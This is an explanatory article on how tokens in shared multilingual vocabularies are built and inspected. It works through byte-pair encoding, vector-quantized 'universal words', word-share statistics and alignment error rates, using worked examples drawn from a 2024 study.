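# What tokens in a shared multilingual vocabulary encode, and how to inspect them

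## Shared vocabularies and what it means for a token to be consistent

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It computes with numbers rather than letters, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into pieces and replaces each piece with a number from a fixed list. Each entry in the list is a token, and the whole list is the model's vocabulary. Most language models that handle several languages, and many translation and speech models, use a shared vocabulary, meaning a single list for all their languages. The same token, such as number 4312, can then appear in English, French and Turkish text, but it doesn't necessarily stand for the same thing each time.

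Each token has an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, often several hundred or several thousand long. The model looks up this vector whenever the token appears in its input and passes it through a stack of processing stages called layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position in the text, mixing in information from other positions. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. If the word "bank" is a single token, it has the same embedding in "she paid the money into the bank" and "she swam to the bank". Its hidden states differ because the layers mix in information from words such as "money" or "swam". Training sets the numbers in the embeddings, starting from random values and adjusting them a little at a time to improve the model's predictions.

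### Subword tokens and codes

Text models mostly use subword tokens, each of which stands for a string of characters that may be a whole word or a piece of one. The usual way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (the units in which computers store characters). It finds the two neighbouring entries that occur together most often in a large sample of text, joins them into a new entry, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. It chooses entries by frequency, without regard to meaning. This happens before the model is trained, and the vocabulary normally stays fixed afterwards.

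Tokenizers can split a word in one language into pieces that include words from another. Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, compared the tokenizers of OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which have 50,257, 100,256 and 199,998 entries. All three split the French word *canard* (duck) into "can" and "ard", and *lapin* (rabbit) into "lap" and "in". English text uses the same tokens for "can" and "lap". In non-Latin scripts, the pieces can be smaller than a letter. An Arabic letter takes two bytes, and 63% of the 36,337 Arabic words in the sample began with the same single byte, so a token for that byte could carry very little information about a word's meaning.

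Subword tokens can still carry some meaning. Across 41 languages, Haslett and Cai found that two words that share a token are closer in meaning, on average, than two random words or two words that share some other string of the same length. But they paired words within one language, so the token "lap" may well be informative among French words and still be unrelated to the English word "lap".

Codes are the other kind of token, and they have no spelling at all. Speech is the natural place for them. As Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens*, point out, text already comes in discrete units with clear boundaries, while a speech signal is continuous. A speech model that needs tokens therefore has to make its own. It computes hidden states from the sound and replaces each hidden state with the number of the nearest vector in a learned table. The table is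 a codebook, an entry in it is a code, and the replacement step is vector quantization:

k = argmin_j ||h − e_j||

Here h is the hidden state, e_j is the j-th codebook vector, the double bars stand for the distance between the two vectors, and "argmin" picks the j that makes this distance smallest. Suppose h is (2, 1) and the codebook has three vectors, (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4). The distances are about 2.2, 1 and 3, so k = 2. The next part of the model receives (3, 1) instead of (2, 1), and the difference between them is lost.

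The codebook is learned during training. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced a method in which each codebook vector moves towards the hidden states for which it was the nearest entry, and an extra penalty keeps the hidden states close to the codebook. Picking the nearest entry is an abrupt choice that gives the training procedure no slope to follow, so the method copies the training signal from the chosen entry directly to the hidden state. This is crude but works. A more persistent problem is codebook collapse, where most hidden states are assigned to a few codes and the rest go unused. *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) still lists it among the field's main challenges.

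Since a code has no spelling, one can learn what it stands for only from how the model uses it. Van den Oord and colleagues did an early version of this with 128 codes for English speech. They matched each code to whichever of 41 phonemes (speech sounds) most often occurred with it. This matching gave the right phoneme 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for random codes. They also cautioned that a code's meaning can depend on the codes before it, so any table that gives each code a single meaning may understate what the sequence carries.

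Codes are rarer for text, which already has tokens. *Machine-Created Universal Language for Cross-lingual Transfer* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) builds a codebook for text with 60,000 entries, meant to serve many languages at once, and calls its codes universal words. Their advantage is that they depend on the hidden state, and so on the context. A subword token belongs to a string, so "bank" gets the same token whether the text is about money or a river. The two uses can get different codes if their hidden states are far enough apart.

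### Counting which words a token stands for

The simplest way to inspect a token is to run text through the tokenizer or the model and record which words receive it. A source word of a token is any word that the model maps to that token. Let n(w, t, l) be the number of times word w receives token t in the text of language l. If a word consists of several subword tokens, it counts once for each of them. Three fractions can be computed from these counts.

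The word share is the fraction of a token's occurrences in one language that come from a given source word:

word share = n(w, t, l) / Σ_w′ n(w′, t, l)

where the sum runs over all words w′ of that language. The reverse share starts from the word and asks how its occurrences spread over tokens:

reverse share = n(w, t, l) / Σ_t′ n(w, t′, l)

The language share ignores words and asks which languages a token's occurrences come from. If N(t, l) is the number of times token t occurs in language l, then

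language share = N(t, l) / Σ_l′ N(t, l′)

and the text samples must be of equal size in every language, or the fraction will mostly reflect which sample was bigger.

The following invented example uses three codes and two tiny samples, 150 words of English and 150 of Spanish. In Spanish, *pan* means bread and *leche* means milk.

| Source word | Code 17 | Code 42 | Code 88 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
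| bread (English) | 60 | 36 | 4 | 100 |
| milk (English) | 0 | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| pan (Spanish) | 90 | 2 | 8 | 100 |
| leche (Spanish) | 0 | 38 | 12 | 50 |

Code 17 is consistent. Its word share is 100% for "bread" in English and 100% for *pan* in Spanish. Its language share is 60/150, or 40%, for English and 60% for Spanish, so it is used somewhat more in Spanish, but this doesn't affect its meaning.

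Code 42 mostly means "bread" in English and "milk" in Spanish, although its language share alone would make it look perfectly bilingual. It occurs 40 times in each language, which gives a language share of exactly 50%. Its word share is 36/40, or 90%, for "bread" in English and 38/40, or 95%, for *leche* in Spanish.

Of the 100 occurrences of "bread", 60% received code 17, 36% code 42 and 4% code 88. Code 17 is therefore a reliable sign of "bread", but 40% of the occurrences of "bread" received other codes, which the reverse shares show and the word shares don't. The two shares can differ even more for rare words. If the English sample also contained "loaf" twice, with code 17 both times, the reverse share of "loaf" for that code would be 100%, but its word share would be 2/62, about 3%, and a table of each token's top source words would leave it out.

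Of the three shares, only the language share depends on sample size. With twice as much Spanish text and the same pattern of use, code 42 would occur 80 times in Spanish, and its language share for English would fall from 50% to 33%. The word shares and reverse shares would not change.

### Five things that "shared" can mean

Someone who calls a token shared may mean that two languages use the same token ID, that they use it about equally often, that it means the same thing in both, that the vectors involved are close together, or that it has the same effect on what the model learns or does. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence, and none guarantees the rest.

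Having the same number in both languages is the easiest kind of consistency to check and the least informative. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) treats tokens as integers, collects the set that occurs in each language's text, and defines the overlap as the intersection of the two sets. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025), a study of transliteration (rewriting a language in another script), also computes its overlap ratio from sets of tokens. A set records only whether a token occurs. In the bread-and-milk example, all three codes occur in both languages, so the overlap is complete, and code 42 counts as much as code 17.

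The language share measures how similar a token's frequency is across languages. This adds information because a token can occur in both languages but appear 10,000 times in English and only twice in Spanish. However, a token with a perfect language share can still mean different things in different languages, as code 42 does.

To find out what a token means, a person or tool has to look at the source words and know that *pan* translates "bread", which the counts don't show. The counts also don't separate the senses of a word. A word share of 100% for "bank" doesn't show whether the token covers the money sense, the river sense or both.

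Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how close two vectors are. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A single token used in two languages has only one input embedding, so there are no two embeddings to compare. Cosine similarity is informative for the embeddings of two different tokens, such as separate subword tokens for "bread" and *pan*, or for the hidden states that one token has in English sentences and in Spanish ones. A high cosine means little without a comparison to unrelated tokens, because hidden states in current models tend to point in broadly similar directions. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured random pairs of tokens as a control.

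They also found similar vectors for tokens whose meanings differed between languages. They trained small models on English plus one other language and, in one setting, let the two languages share only the tokens whose meanings matched worst. With Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, these mismatched tokens had more similar vectors than the tokens that matched in meaning, because they had the same token ID. This reversal did not appear with Spanish and German, the languages closest to English in the study.

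The effect on learning is the hardest to establish because it requires training models that differ in what they share, not just counting tokens or comparing vectors. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, using two copies of English with the same text and segmentation but separate token numbers. Every token in one copy had a counterpart in the other with the same meaning and frequency. Even so, seeing a fact in one copy gave the model practically no help with it in the other. The embeddings of the two copies had a similar overall arrangement, but those of matching tokens did not lie near each other.

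When Kallini and colleagues shared only the tokens whose meanings matched poorly across the two languages, their models still transferred skills from English to the other language better than models with no shared tokens. A shared token can therefore help a model learn without having a consistent meaning, and a good test score for the whole model is weak evidence that its tokens mean the same thing across languages.

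### Two ways to go wrong

If consistency means sameness of meaning, a vocabulary can fail in two ways. It can use one token for several meanings, as code 42 does with bread and milk, which is visible in the word shares. It can also split one meaning across several tokens, which is visible in the reverse shares. For example, "bread" is split between codes 17 and 42, and milk is mostly code 88 in English but mostly code 42 in Spanish.

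It is trivial to avoid one of these errors if you ignore the other. A vocabulary with a single token never splits a meaning, and a vocabulary with a new token for every occurrence of every word never merges two. Any report that covers only one of the errors should therefore make a reader suspicious. This includes tables that list the top source words of each token, because every list can look coherent even when half the occurrences of each word were assigned to other tokens.

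Subword tokens and codes tend to fail in different ways. Subword tokens follow spelling, so "duck" and the French *canard* get different tokens even though they mean the same thing. When two languages use the same string, it gets the same tokens in both, even if the meanings differ. False friends are the best-known example. Codes don't depend on spelling, but plain vector quantization doesn't require each meaning to have exactly one code. Liang and colleagues found that their model often produced several codes for one concept when it was trained without an extra objective that pushes translated words towards the same code. Codebook collapse can cause the opposite problem, because when only a few codes are in regular use, each has to cover many meanings.

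How much of this counts as an error depends on how finely one wants to distinguish meanings. For example, English "a" and the French pair *un* and *une* could have one token or two. Merging them loses the grammatical gender, which French needs and English doesn't have. There is no neutral way to choose between these options, even with the inspection methods.

### Parallel text and word alignment

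Checking meaning across languages requires a record of which words translate which. A bilingual dictionary is one such record, but it lists words without their contexts. Parallel text, which is text paired with its translation, usually sentence by sentence, shows words in context. Word alignment marks which words correspond within each pair of sentences. In "the bread is old" and *el pan es viejo*, the words correspond one to one, in the same order. In "it is raining" and *llueve*, a single Spanish word corresponds to the whole English sentence. Many small grammatical words have no counterpart.

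With alignments, one can check tokens occurrence by occurrence. Suppose the 100 uses of "bread" and the 100 uses of *pan* in the example were translations of each other, pair by pair. From the totals alone, anywhere from 50 to 66 pairs could have the same code on both sides. Finding the actual number requires the links between individual words.

People can draw these links by hand, and small hand-made collections exist for testing, but larger jobs need a program. The older programs, from the 1990s and 2000s, estimated from the parallel text itself how likely each word was to translate each other word. Newer ones use the hidden states of a multilingual model. Dou and Neubig (2021), in *Word Alignment by Fine-tuning Embeddings on Parallel Corpora*, set out the procedure that many later systems follow:

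1. Run both sentences through the model and take the hidden states from one middle layer.
2. Multiply every hidden state of one sentence with every hidden state of the other (the dot product, a measure of similarity) and arrange the results in a grid.
3. Turn each word's row of similarities into probabilities that add up to one, and do the same in the other direction.
4. Keep a link only if its probability exceeds a small threshold in both directions.
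5. Link two words if any of their subword tokens are linked.

The standard score is the alignment error rate, which compares a program's links with those of human annotators. In the simple case it works like this. If the program proposes ten links, the annotators marked ten, and eight are in both lists, the rate is 1 − (8 + 8)/(10 + 10), or 20%. (Some test sets also have links that annotators marked as merely possible, and the full formula is more lenient about those.)

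Automatic alignment currently works well for some languages and poorly for others. *OmniAlign* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for one recent multilingual aligner of 2.7% on French and English, 8.5% on Chinese and English, 11.0% on German and English, and 29.6% on Japanese and English. A competing program with a separate model for each language pair had an error rate of 14.3% on Japanese, though it did much worse on long passages. GIZA++, a statistical program from 2003, had 5.9% on French and 48.0% on Japanese. So a check that relies on automatic links will make tokens look less consistent in Japanese than in French even if they are equally consistent in both.

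The mistakes also follow patterns. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) reports that false links in whole documents cluster on recurring names and on conjunctions, prepositions and punctuation marks. Within sentences, an aligner can also link words that are the same type but differ in meaning. When Liang and colleagues replaced an English sentence with a similar one that no longer translated its Chinese partner, their aligner still linked the Chinese word for "I" to "He" and the word for "one" to "two". An ordinary sentence has only one or two pronouns or numbers, so an aligner can pick the right partner just by matching the type of word. It can therefore score well without distinguishing meanings as finely as a check on tokens requires.

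An aligner of this type links words with similar hidden states, and a codebook gives the same code to hidden states near the same vector. Agreement between codes and links is therefore partly circular if both use the same model, or if the codebook's training used the aligner's links, as it did for Liang and colleagues. Links drawn by human annotators don't have this problem, but the test sets that Yang and colleagues used contain only 98 to 582 sentence pairs per language pair, too few to judge much beyond the most common words.

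## Universal words traced to their source words

Liang and colleagues built their universal words at Microsoft Research Asia in 2023 as an alternative to translating everything into English. Suppose someone wants a program that spots contradictions in Swahili text but has training examples only in English. They could translate the Swahili into English and run an English program on the result. A person can read the translation, but translating changes the word order, so the method fails on tasks that need a label for each word, such as marking people's names. The main alternative to translation is to train one multilingual model on the English examples and apply it directly to Swahili. This scored about three points higher on a standard test of understanding, but it has no intermediate step that a person can read.

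The universal words are meant to be readable and to keep the word order. The model replaces each subword token, in order, with exactly one code. The vocabulary has 60,000 codes for 15 languages, including English, French, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Urdu. Liang and colleagues chose this size because well-known English models have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens.

### Building the vocabulary

Liang and colleagues start with an ordinary multilingual model, which has 12 layers and 250,000 subword tokens. They trained it on web text in all 15 languages by masked-language modelling, in which a program hides some of the tokens and the model learns to predict them from the rest. The training text at this stage contains no translations. Even so, if the model reads "the bread is old" and *el pan es viejo*, the hidden state of *pan* usually resembles that of "bread" more than those of "is" or "old".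 This is a weak kind of similarity, because two hidden states can be the best match within a pair of sentences and still be far apart.

The next step turns these best matches into word alignments, using the procedure of Dou and Neubig described above. Layer 8 of a similar 12-layer model had given them the best alignments. Without training on parallel text, the procedure had error rates of 5.6% on French and English, 17.4% on German and English, and 18.1% on Chinese and English. Because layer 8 had worked best, Liang and colleagues kept the first 8 layers as an encoder, which turns text into codes, and used the last 4 as a decoder, which turns codes back into text.

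Their parallel text is OPUS-100, introduced in *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation* (2020). It has up to a million sentence pairs for each language, and one side of every pair is English. Training therefore never pairs a French word directly with a Chinese one, and the two come to share a code mostly through the English words they both translate. The collection also mixes film subtitles, software documentation and the Bible without balancing them, which affects which senses of a word appear in training.

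With the links in hand, contrastive learning pulls the hidden states of linked words together and pushes those of other words apart. Let s_i be the hidden state of word i in one sentence and t_j that of word j in the other. P_ij is 1 if the aligner linked the two words and 0 otherwise, and N_ij is 1 if the pair counts as a negative example. The loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

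loss = −log Σ P_ij exp(s_i · t_j) + log Σ [P_ij exp(s_i · t_j) + N_ij exp(s_i · t_j)]

where the sums run over all pairs of words. If p is the total for the linked pairs and n the total for the negative ones, this is just −log(p / (p + n)). Suppose there is one linked pair with a dot product of 2 and three negative pairs with a dot product of 1. Then p is about 7.4, n is about 8.2 and the loss is 0.74. If training raises the first dot product to 4 and lowers the others to 0, the loss falls to 0.05.

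Liang and colleagues drop unlinked pairs from the negatives when the two words mean the same thing. For example, in "He bought two books and two pens", the aligner links the first "two" to the first *deux* in the French translation and the second "two" to the second *deux*. The first "two" and the second *deux* are unlinked, but pushing them apart would be a mistake because they have the same meaning.

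A harder problem is that the aligner can link "one" with "two", as the earlier example showed, and a contrastive loss on single sentence pairs would then pull them even closer. To address this, Liang and colleagues joined several sentence pairs into one long pair. They aligned each original pair separately, so that the extra words couldn't affect the links, and then treated words from different pairs as negatives. If one pair contains "one" and another contains *deux*, the loss pushes these words apart. With four pairs of ten-word sentences, the grid has 1,600 cells instead of the 400 in four separate grids, and the 1,200 new cells can supply negative examples. Memory use and training time also grow quickly, so Liang and colleagues stopped at four pairs.

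The last step creates the codes by vector quantization, and the decoder tries to restore the original sentence from them. The loss has four terms:

loss = −log P(S|E) + ||sg(E) − H|| + ||E − sg(H)|| + loss_CA

Here S is the sentence, H the hidden states and E the vectors of the chosen codes. The first term is small when the decoder gives the original sentence a high probability. (The paper prints this term without its minus sign, but training that minimises the loss needs it.) The second and third terms both measure the distance between the hidden states and the codes. The stop-gradient operator, "sg", holds whatever it is applied to fixed, so the second term moves the hidden states towards the codes, and the third moves the codes towards the hidden states.

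In practice the third term moved the codes too slowly. Liang and colleagues replaced it with a running average, a variant that van den Oord and colleagues had described. For each code, the program keeps a running count N of the hidden states it receives and a running sum m of those hidden states:

N ← γN + (1 − γ)n

m ← γm + (1 − γ)Σh

e = m / N

Here, n is the number of hidden states that the code received in the latest batch of text, Σh is their sum, and e is the new code vector. Van den Oord and colleagues found that γ = 0.99 worked well, which gives the latest batch a weight of 1%. A code's vector is thus an average of the hidden states it has recently received, and frequent source words influence it more than rare ones.

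These three parts are standard vector quantization. The fourth term, loss_CA, is the new one, and it uses the word alignments. When two aligned words receive different codes, a and b, the program selects one of the codes to push away. The choice depends on how many natural-language words the model maps to each. If the program selects code a, with vector e_a, and the hidden state that received it is h_a, it creates a fake hidden state on the far side of the code:

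h′_a = e_a + λ(e_a − h_a)

loss_CA = ||e_a − h′_a||

The code then moves towards the fake hidden state, and so away from the real one. Take the hidden state (2, 1) and the code vectors (3, 1) and (2, 4) from the earlier example of quantization, and call the codes a and b. Code a is nearer, at a distance of 1, while b is 3 away. With λ = 0.5, an arbitrary value for illustration, the fake hidden state is at (3.5, 1). If a moved all the way there, and the program repeated the step twice more, its distance from the real hidden state would grow to 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4. Code b would now be nearer, and both aligned words would receive it. (In training the moves are smaller and the other terms interfere, but this is the idea.)

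The push affects every word that uses code a, not just the word that triggered it. If "chair" and "stool" share a code that is displaced this way, "stool" also needs another code, even if the aligner never linked it to anything. Wrong links can also merge words that don't belong together. An occasional error probably does little harm because other sentences counteract it, but a systematic one could end up in the vocabulary.

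The first term works against merging. To restore a sentence exactly, the decoder must distinguish "He" from "he" and *un* from *une*. The neighbouring codes provide some of this information, but separate codes would make exact restoration easier. The finished vocabulary is a compromise between restoring the original words and giving translations the same code, so some codes may not correspond to a dictionary meaning.

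### Tracing a code back to words

Tracing a code back to its source words takes the following steps:

1. Collect text in each language. It doesn't have to be parallel.
2. Run each sentence through the encoder and replace every hidden state with the number of its nearest code.
3. At each position, record the language, the source word, the code and where the sentence can be found.
4. For each language and code, count how often each source word occurs.
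5. Divide each count by the code's total in that language, which gives the word shares.
6. Sort the source words by their shares and list the top ones.

This procedure doesn't use the decoder, so it works for any model that assigns one code to each position in a text, as long as the codes line up with the words.

Liang and colleagues give an example that shows what the records in step 3 look like. It is the sentence "He is sitting in a chair" with its French and Chinese translations:

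| English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| He: 45816 | Il: 45816 | 他: 45816 |
| is: 36575 | est: 55230 | 正: 36575 |
| sitting: 44530 | assis: 44530 | 坐在: 44530 |
| in: 43023 | sur: 7419 | 上: 17777 |
| a: 29017 | une: 29017 | (no article) |
| chair: 43227 | chaise: 43227 | 椅: 43227, 子: 32533 |

The table lines up the words by meaning, although 上 (on) comes last in the Chinese sentence. The words for "he", "sitting" and "chair" have the same code in all three languages. The prepositions have different codes, as do the French *est* and the English "is".

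The tokenizer splits the Chinese word for chair, 椅子, into two tokens, so it has two codes. The source words are actually subword tokens, which Liang and colleagues count as the tokenizer produces them. "Chair" and "chair" are therefore different source words, and so are two versions of the same string if only one has a space before it. To get shares for whole words, one has to join the pieces first and decide what to do when their codes differ.

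### Reading the rows

Liang and colleagues list the top two source words for seven codes in English, French and Chinese. The percentages in their tracing table are word shares. Translations are in brackets, and where a row has the same string twice, an ellipsis marks the version without a space before it:

| Code | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43227 | chair 46%, wheelchair 33% | fauteuil (armchair) 44%, chaise (chair) 35% | 椅 (chair) 95%, 凳 (stool) 3% |
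| 38789 | Chair 40%, Chairman 28% | président (president, chairman) 48%, …président 21% | 主席 (chairman, president) 98%, 院长 (head of an institution) 1% |
| 36575 | is 68%, s 32% | est (is) 49%, a (has) 18% | 正在 (in progress) 64%, 正 (in progress) 22% |
| 29017 | a 92%, an 7% | un (a) 37%, une (a) 28% | 一个 (a, one) 69%, 一 (one) 11% |
| 45816 | He 94%, he 4% | Il (he) 89%, il 5% | 他 (he) 95%, He 2% |
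| 28168 | She 77%, she 21% | Elle (she) 76%, elle 19% | 她 (she) 81%, …她 17% |
| 10816 | our 100%, Our 0% | notre (our) 57%, nos (our) 41% | 我们 (we) 81%, 我国 (our country) 9% |

Code 43227 covers a broader concept than "chair", its obvious gloss, something like "a seat for one person". Liang and colleagues describe it as a piece of furniture for one person to sit on, but a third of its English occurrences are "wheelchair". Its most common French source word means "armchair", and its Chinese source words include one for "stool".

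The wheelchairs are probably there because the French for wheelchair is *fauteuil roulant*, literally a rolling armchair. The aligner would link "wheelchair" to *fauteuil* in some sentences and "chair" to *fauteuil* in others, and a loss that pushes aligned words towards a single code would then tend to bring all three together. Chinese would have a similar effect, because its word for wheelchair, 轮椅, contains the character for chair. This explanation fits the row, but confirming it would require the alignments.

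In another way, the code is narrower than the English word. A chair can also be the person who runs a meeting, and in the sentence "She serves as the chair in our committee" the word received code 38789. Here the columns are more informative together than separately. *Président* and 主席, the Chinese title of China's president, can both mean the head of a state or of a committee. The English words "Chair" and "Chairman" suggest the committee. But the table doesn't list the words behind 32% of the English occurrences, and if "President" is among them, code 38789 covers heads of state as well.

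Code 36575 has no such gloss. Its English words are "is" and "s", the piece left over when the tokenizer splits a contraction such as "he's". Its Chinese words are 正在 and 正, which come before a verb to mark an action as in progress. The ordinary Chinese verb for "to be", 是, isn't in the list, which suggests that the code doesn't represent the "is" of "the bread is old". Chinese grammar distinguishes an action in progress from a lasting state, but English uses "is" with an "-ing" verb for both, as in "he is getting dressed" (an action) and "he is wearing fine clothes" (a state).

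So the code seems to stand for a grammatical role, the word that goes with a main verb and marks its action as going on now. This fits the English and Chinese columns well, but the French column only in part, because French normally uses the simple present where English uses a form like "is sitting". French speakers can stress that an action is in progress with *est en train de*, which contains *est*, but *est* is also a general word for "is", and *a* means "has".

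The French word *a* could have come to share this code in at least three ways. It forms the past tense, as in *il a mangé*, which English can express as "he's eaten", with the same "s" as in "he's eating". It is also part of *il y a*, which means "there is". Or a code for short words that come before verbs may have been useful to the decoder. The percentages are compatible with all three explanations, so deciding between them would require checking the sentences in which *a* received the code.

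The example sentences also show that *est* has at least two codes besides 36575. It has code 55230 in *Il est assis sur une chaise* (he is seated on a chair) and code 22312 in *Elle est la présidente* (she is the chair). The codes may reflect differences in grammar between the three uses, but two sentences are too few to be sure. "Is" would be a poor translation of code 36575 even in French, where the code's most common source word is *est*, which usually means "is".

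The three columns for code 45816 together suggest that it means "he" as the first word of a sentence. Its English occurrences are 94% "He" and only 4% "he". The lower-case form is common in most English text, so most of its occurrences have probably gone to some other code. Chinese has no capital letters, but 95% of the code's Chinese column is the version of 他 that the tokenizer uses after a space or at the start of a text. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so this version will mostly be at the start of a sentence. Code 28168 has the same preference with "she", but less strongly. Such details help the decoder restore the original text, but a one-word gloss hides them.

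In the row for code 10816, the French singular *notre* and plural *nos* are merged, which removes a distinction that English "our" doesn't make. The main Chinese source word is 我们, which dictionaries translate as "we" or "us". It can mean "our" in the right context or when the particle 的 follows. The other Chinese source word, 我国, means "our country", so it includes a noun that the English and French words lack. A person who knew only the Chinese column would probably translate the code as "we".

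### What a list of top words leaves out

Percentages without counts don't show how much text they are based on. The 46% for "chair" and 33% for "wheelchair" could come from 11 and 8 occurrences out of 24, or from 11,000 and 8,000 out of 24,000. With 24 independent occurrences, the 95% confidence interval for the share of "chair" would run from about 28% to 65%. With 24,000, the interval would stay within one percentage point of 46%.

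The percentages also don't show which codes a word's other occurrences received. "Chair" is far more common than "wheelchair" in ordinary English, so their similar shares are surprising. Perhaps the text mentioned wheelchairs often, or perhaps most uses of "chair" received other codes. The share of "chair" occurrences that received this code would show which, but the table doesn't give it. Liang and colleagues also don't name the text behind the table when they introduce it, and a code's top words may differ between film subtitles and software documentation.

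Words outside the top two can make up a large share of a code's occurrences. For code 36575 in French, the two listed words account for 67%. The other 33% must come from at least two more words, because none of them can have a larger share than the second word's 18%. They could be other forms of "to be", which would support the grammatical reading, or they could be unrelated. For code 29017, the indefinite article, 35% of the French occurrences are unlisted.

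In the paper's example sentences about the committee, the lower-case "chair" and the French *présidente* both have code 38789, and 我们的 (our) has code 10816. None of the three is among the top two source words for its code, so a reader who used the table as a dictionary would not find them.

Short grammatical words such as *a* are especially hard to interpret from a list without contexts. It would help to print a few sentences next to each source word, chosen at random because researchers tend to pick the clearest ones. It would also help to split the counts by neighbouring word. If *a* usually came after *il y*, the "there is" explanation would be right.

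The seven codes are not a random sample either. All of them occur in the two groups of example sentences that Liang and colleagues use to show that translations share codes. The codes for "sitting" and "committee" also have the same number in all three languages, but the table has no row for them. The table doesn't include any code that seems incoherent or that occurs in only one language. It also covers only three of the 15 languages, so it has no rows for Swahili, Urdu or Thai.

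A random sample would support stronger claims, but even if a person checked seven random codes and found no faults, up to about 35% of the vocabulary could still be faulty at 95% confidence. With 300 random codes and no faults, the limit would be about 1%. The person would also have to decide whether to count each code equally or in proportion to its use, since a vocabulary can have thousands of bad codes that hardly ever occur.

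### Word frequencies as weights, and the score on XNLI

Liang and colleagues also used the frequencies of the source words inside a model. A model that reads codes needs an embedding for each of them, and learning these from scratch is expensive. In their smaller experiments they skipped this step and built the embedding of each code from those of its source words:

v(k) = Σ f(w) v(w)

The sum runs over the source words w of code k, v(w) is the original model's embedding of w, and f(w) is the frequency of w. The vector for code 43227 is therefore a mixture of the vectors for "chair", *chaise*, 椅 and the code's other source words, with more weight on the frequent ones. Because the source words determine the vector, any odd word among them becomes part of the model's input. The mixture need not have a clear meaning, since the vectors for "bread" and "milk" can be averaged as easily as those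 for two words for chair.

For the main experiments, Liang and colleagues converted all their training text into codes and trained new models on the codes. They tested these models on XNLI, a set of sentence pairs in 15 languages. After training on English examples only, the model has to decide whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The larger model answered 77.6% correctly, compared with 75.7% for XLM-R Base, a widely used multilingual model of the same size that reads subword tokens.

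This was a good result for its time, but it isn't clear how much of it came from shared meanings. A vocabulary of 60,000 needs a much smaller embedding table than one of 250,000, and Liang and colleagues used the freed parameters to give the model longer vectors and 17 layers instead of 12. Their smaller model, which kept the 12 layers and vector length of XLM-R Base, matched its score of 75.7% with about half as many parameters. Other improvements have since had similar effects without universal words. *mmBERT* (2025), a multilingual model that reads ordinary text, scored 77.1% against 74.6% for XLM-R Base. XLM-R Base scored differently in the two comparisons because their set-ups differ, so 77.6% and 77.1% aren't directly comparable.

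Even a large gain would be weak evidence about any one code, because the score is an average over many sentences and thousands of codes. If code 43227 covered carpets as well as chairs, this could lower the score only on sentences where the difference affects the answer, and the model could often infer which was meant from the other words. In the smaller experiments, the score depended only loosely on whether aligned words shared a code. When Liang and colleagues removed loss_CA, aligned words received the same code noticeably less often, but the XNLI score fell only from 74.0% to 73.7%. When they also removed the contrastive loss, very few aligned words shared a code, but the model was still right in 69.7% of cases.

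## Testing the universal words beyond the table

Most rows of the tracing table, which maps codes to words, look sensible. The results are less tidy when we start from words and look at their codes. Only four of the six codes for the English sentence "He is sitting in a chair" recur in the French translation, and only four in the Chinese one.

Liang and colleagues print three more English sentences with Chinese translations: "She serves as the chair in our committee", "Do cats eat fish" and "I am going to play basketball". The four sentences contain 24 English words, and 13 of them have a code that also occurs in the translation. These 13 include all the nouns and pronouns but none of the prepositions. Among the verbs, "eat" has the same code as 吃, but "play" has a different code from 打, the Chinese verb for playing basketball. 打 often means "hit", which might explain the mismatch, although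 the codes are supposed to take context into account, and this sentence is about basketball.

*Est* is the main French source word of code 36575, but it received two other codes in the example sentences. This can happen because the table's 49% is the share of the code's occurrences that come from *est*, not the share of *est*'s occurrences that receive the code. If code 36575 appeared 1,000 times in the French sample and *est* appeared 10,000 times, 490 uses of *est* would have that code and about 95% would have others.

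In a larger sample of text, French source words had 1.79 different codes on average, English words 1.67 and Chinese words 1.92. These averages are rough, since other figures that Liang and colleagues give for the same French sample imply a French average of about 1.4. A word that occurs only once can have only one code, so common words such as *est* probably have more than the average.

### Using the codes as a word aligner

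Four hand-picked sentences can't give an estimate, but Liang and colleagues also tested the codes as a word aligner, linking two words in a sentence pair whenever both had the same code. They compared these links with links that people had drawn for German, French and Chinese, each paired with English. The three collections are small. Dou and Neubig, who also used them, counted 508, 447 and 450 sentence pairs.

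Och and Ney (2003), in *A Systematic Comparison of Various Statistical Alignment Models*, defined the measures for this kind of comparison. In their scheme, two annotators mark each link as either sure or merely possible. "Possible" is mainly for idioms, free translations and small grammatical words that have no clear counterpart. A link is sure only if both annotators call it sure, and it is possible if at least one of them marked it at all. The measures are

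precision = |A ∩ P| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ S| / |S|

alignment error rate = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

A is the set of links that the program proposes, S is the set of sure links, and P is the set of all possible links, including the sure ones. The bars give the number of links in a set, and ∩ gives the links that two sets share. Suppose the annotators marked 100 sure links and 40 merely possible ones. A program proposes 60 links, of which 51 are sure, 3 possible and 6 wrong. Its precision is 54/60, or 90%, its recall is 51/100, or 51%, and its error rate is 1 − (51 + 54)/(60 + 100), or 34%. These formulas are still standard, and Wastl and colleagues used them in 2026.

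The results for the codes are close to this example. Liang and colleagues report averages over the three language pairs, for the full system and for versions with parts removed:

| Version | Precision | Recall | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, joining four sentence pairs | 90.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Joining two sentence pairs | 90.5% | 49.5% | 36.6% |
| Single sentence pairs | 90.1% | 46.0% | 39.8% |
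| Without loss_CA | 89.1% | 42.3% | 43.4% |
| Without loss_CA and the contrastive loss | 69.2% | 11.5% | 80.9% |

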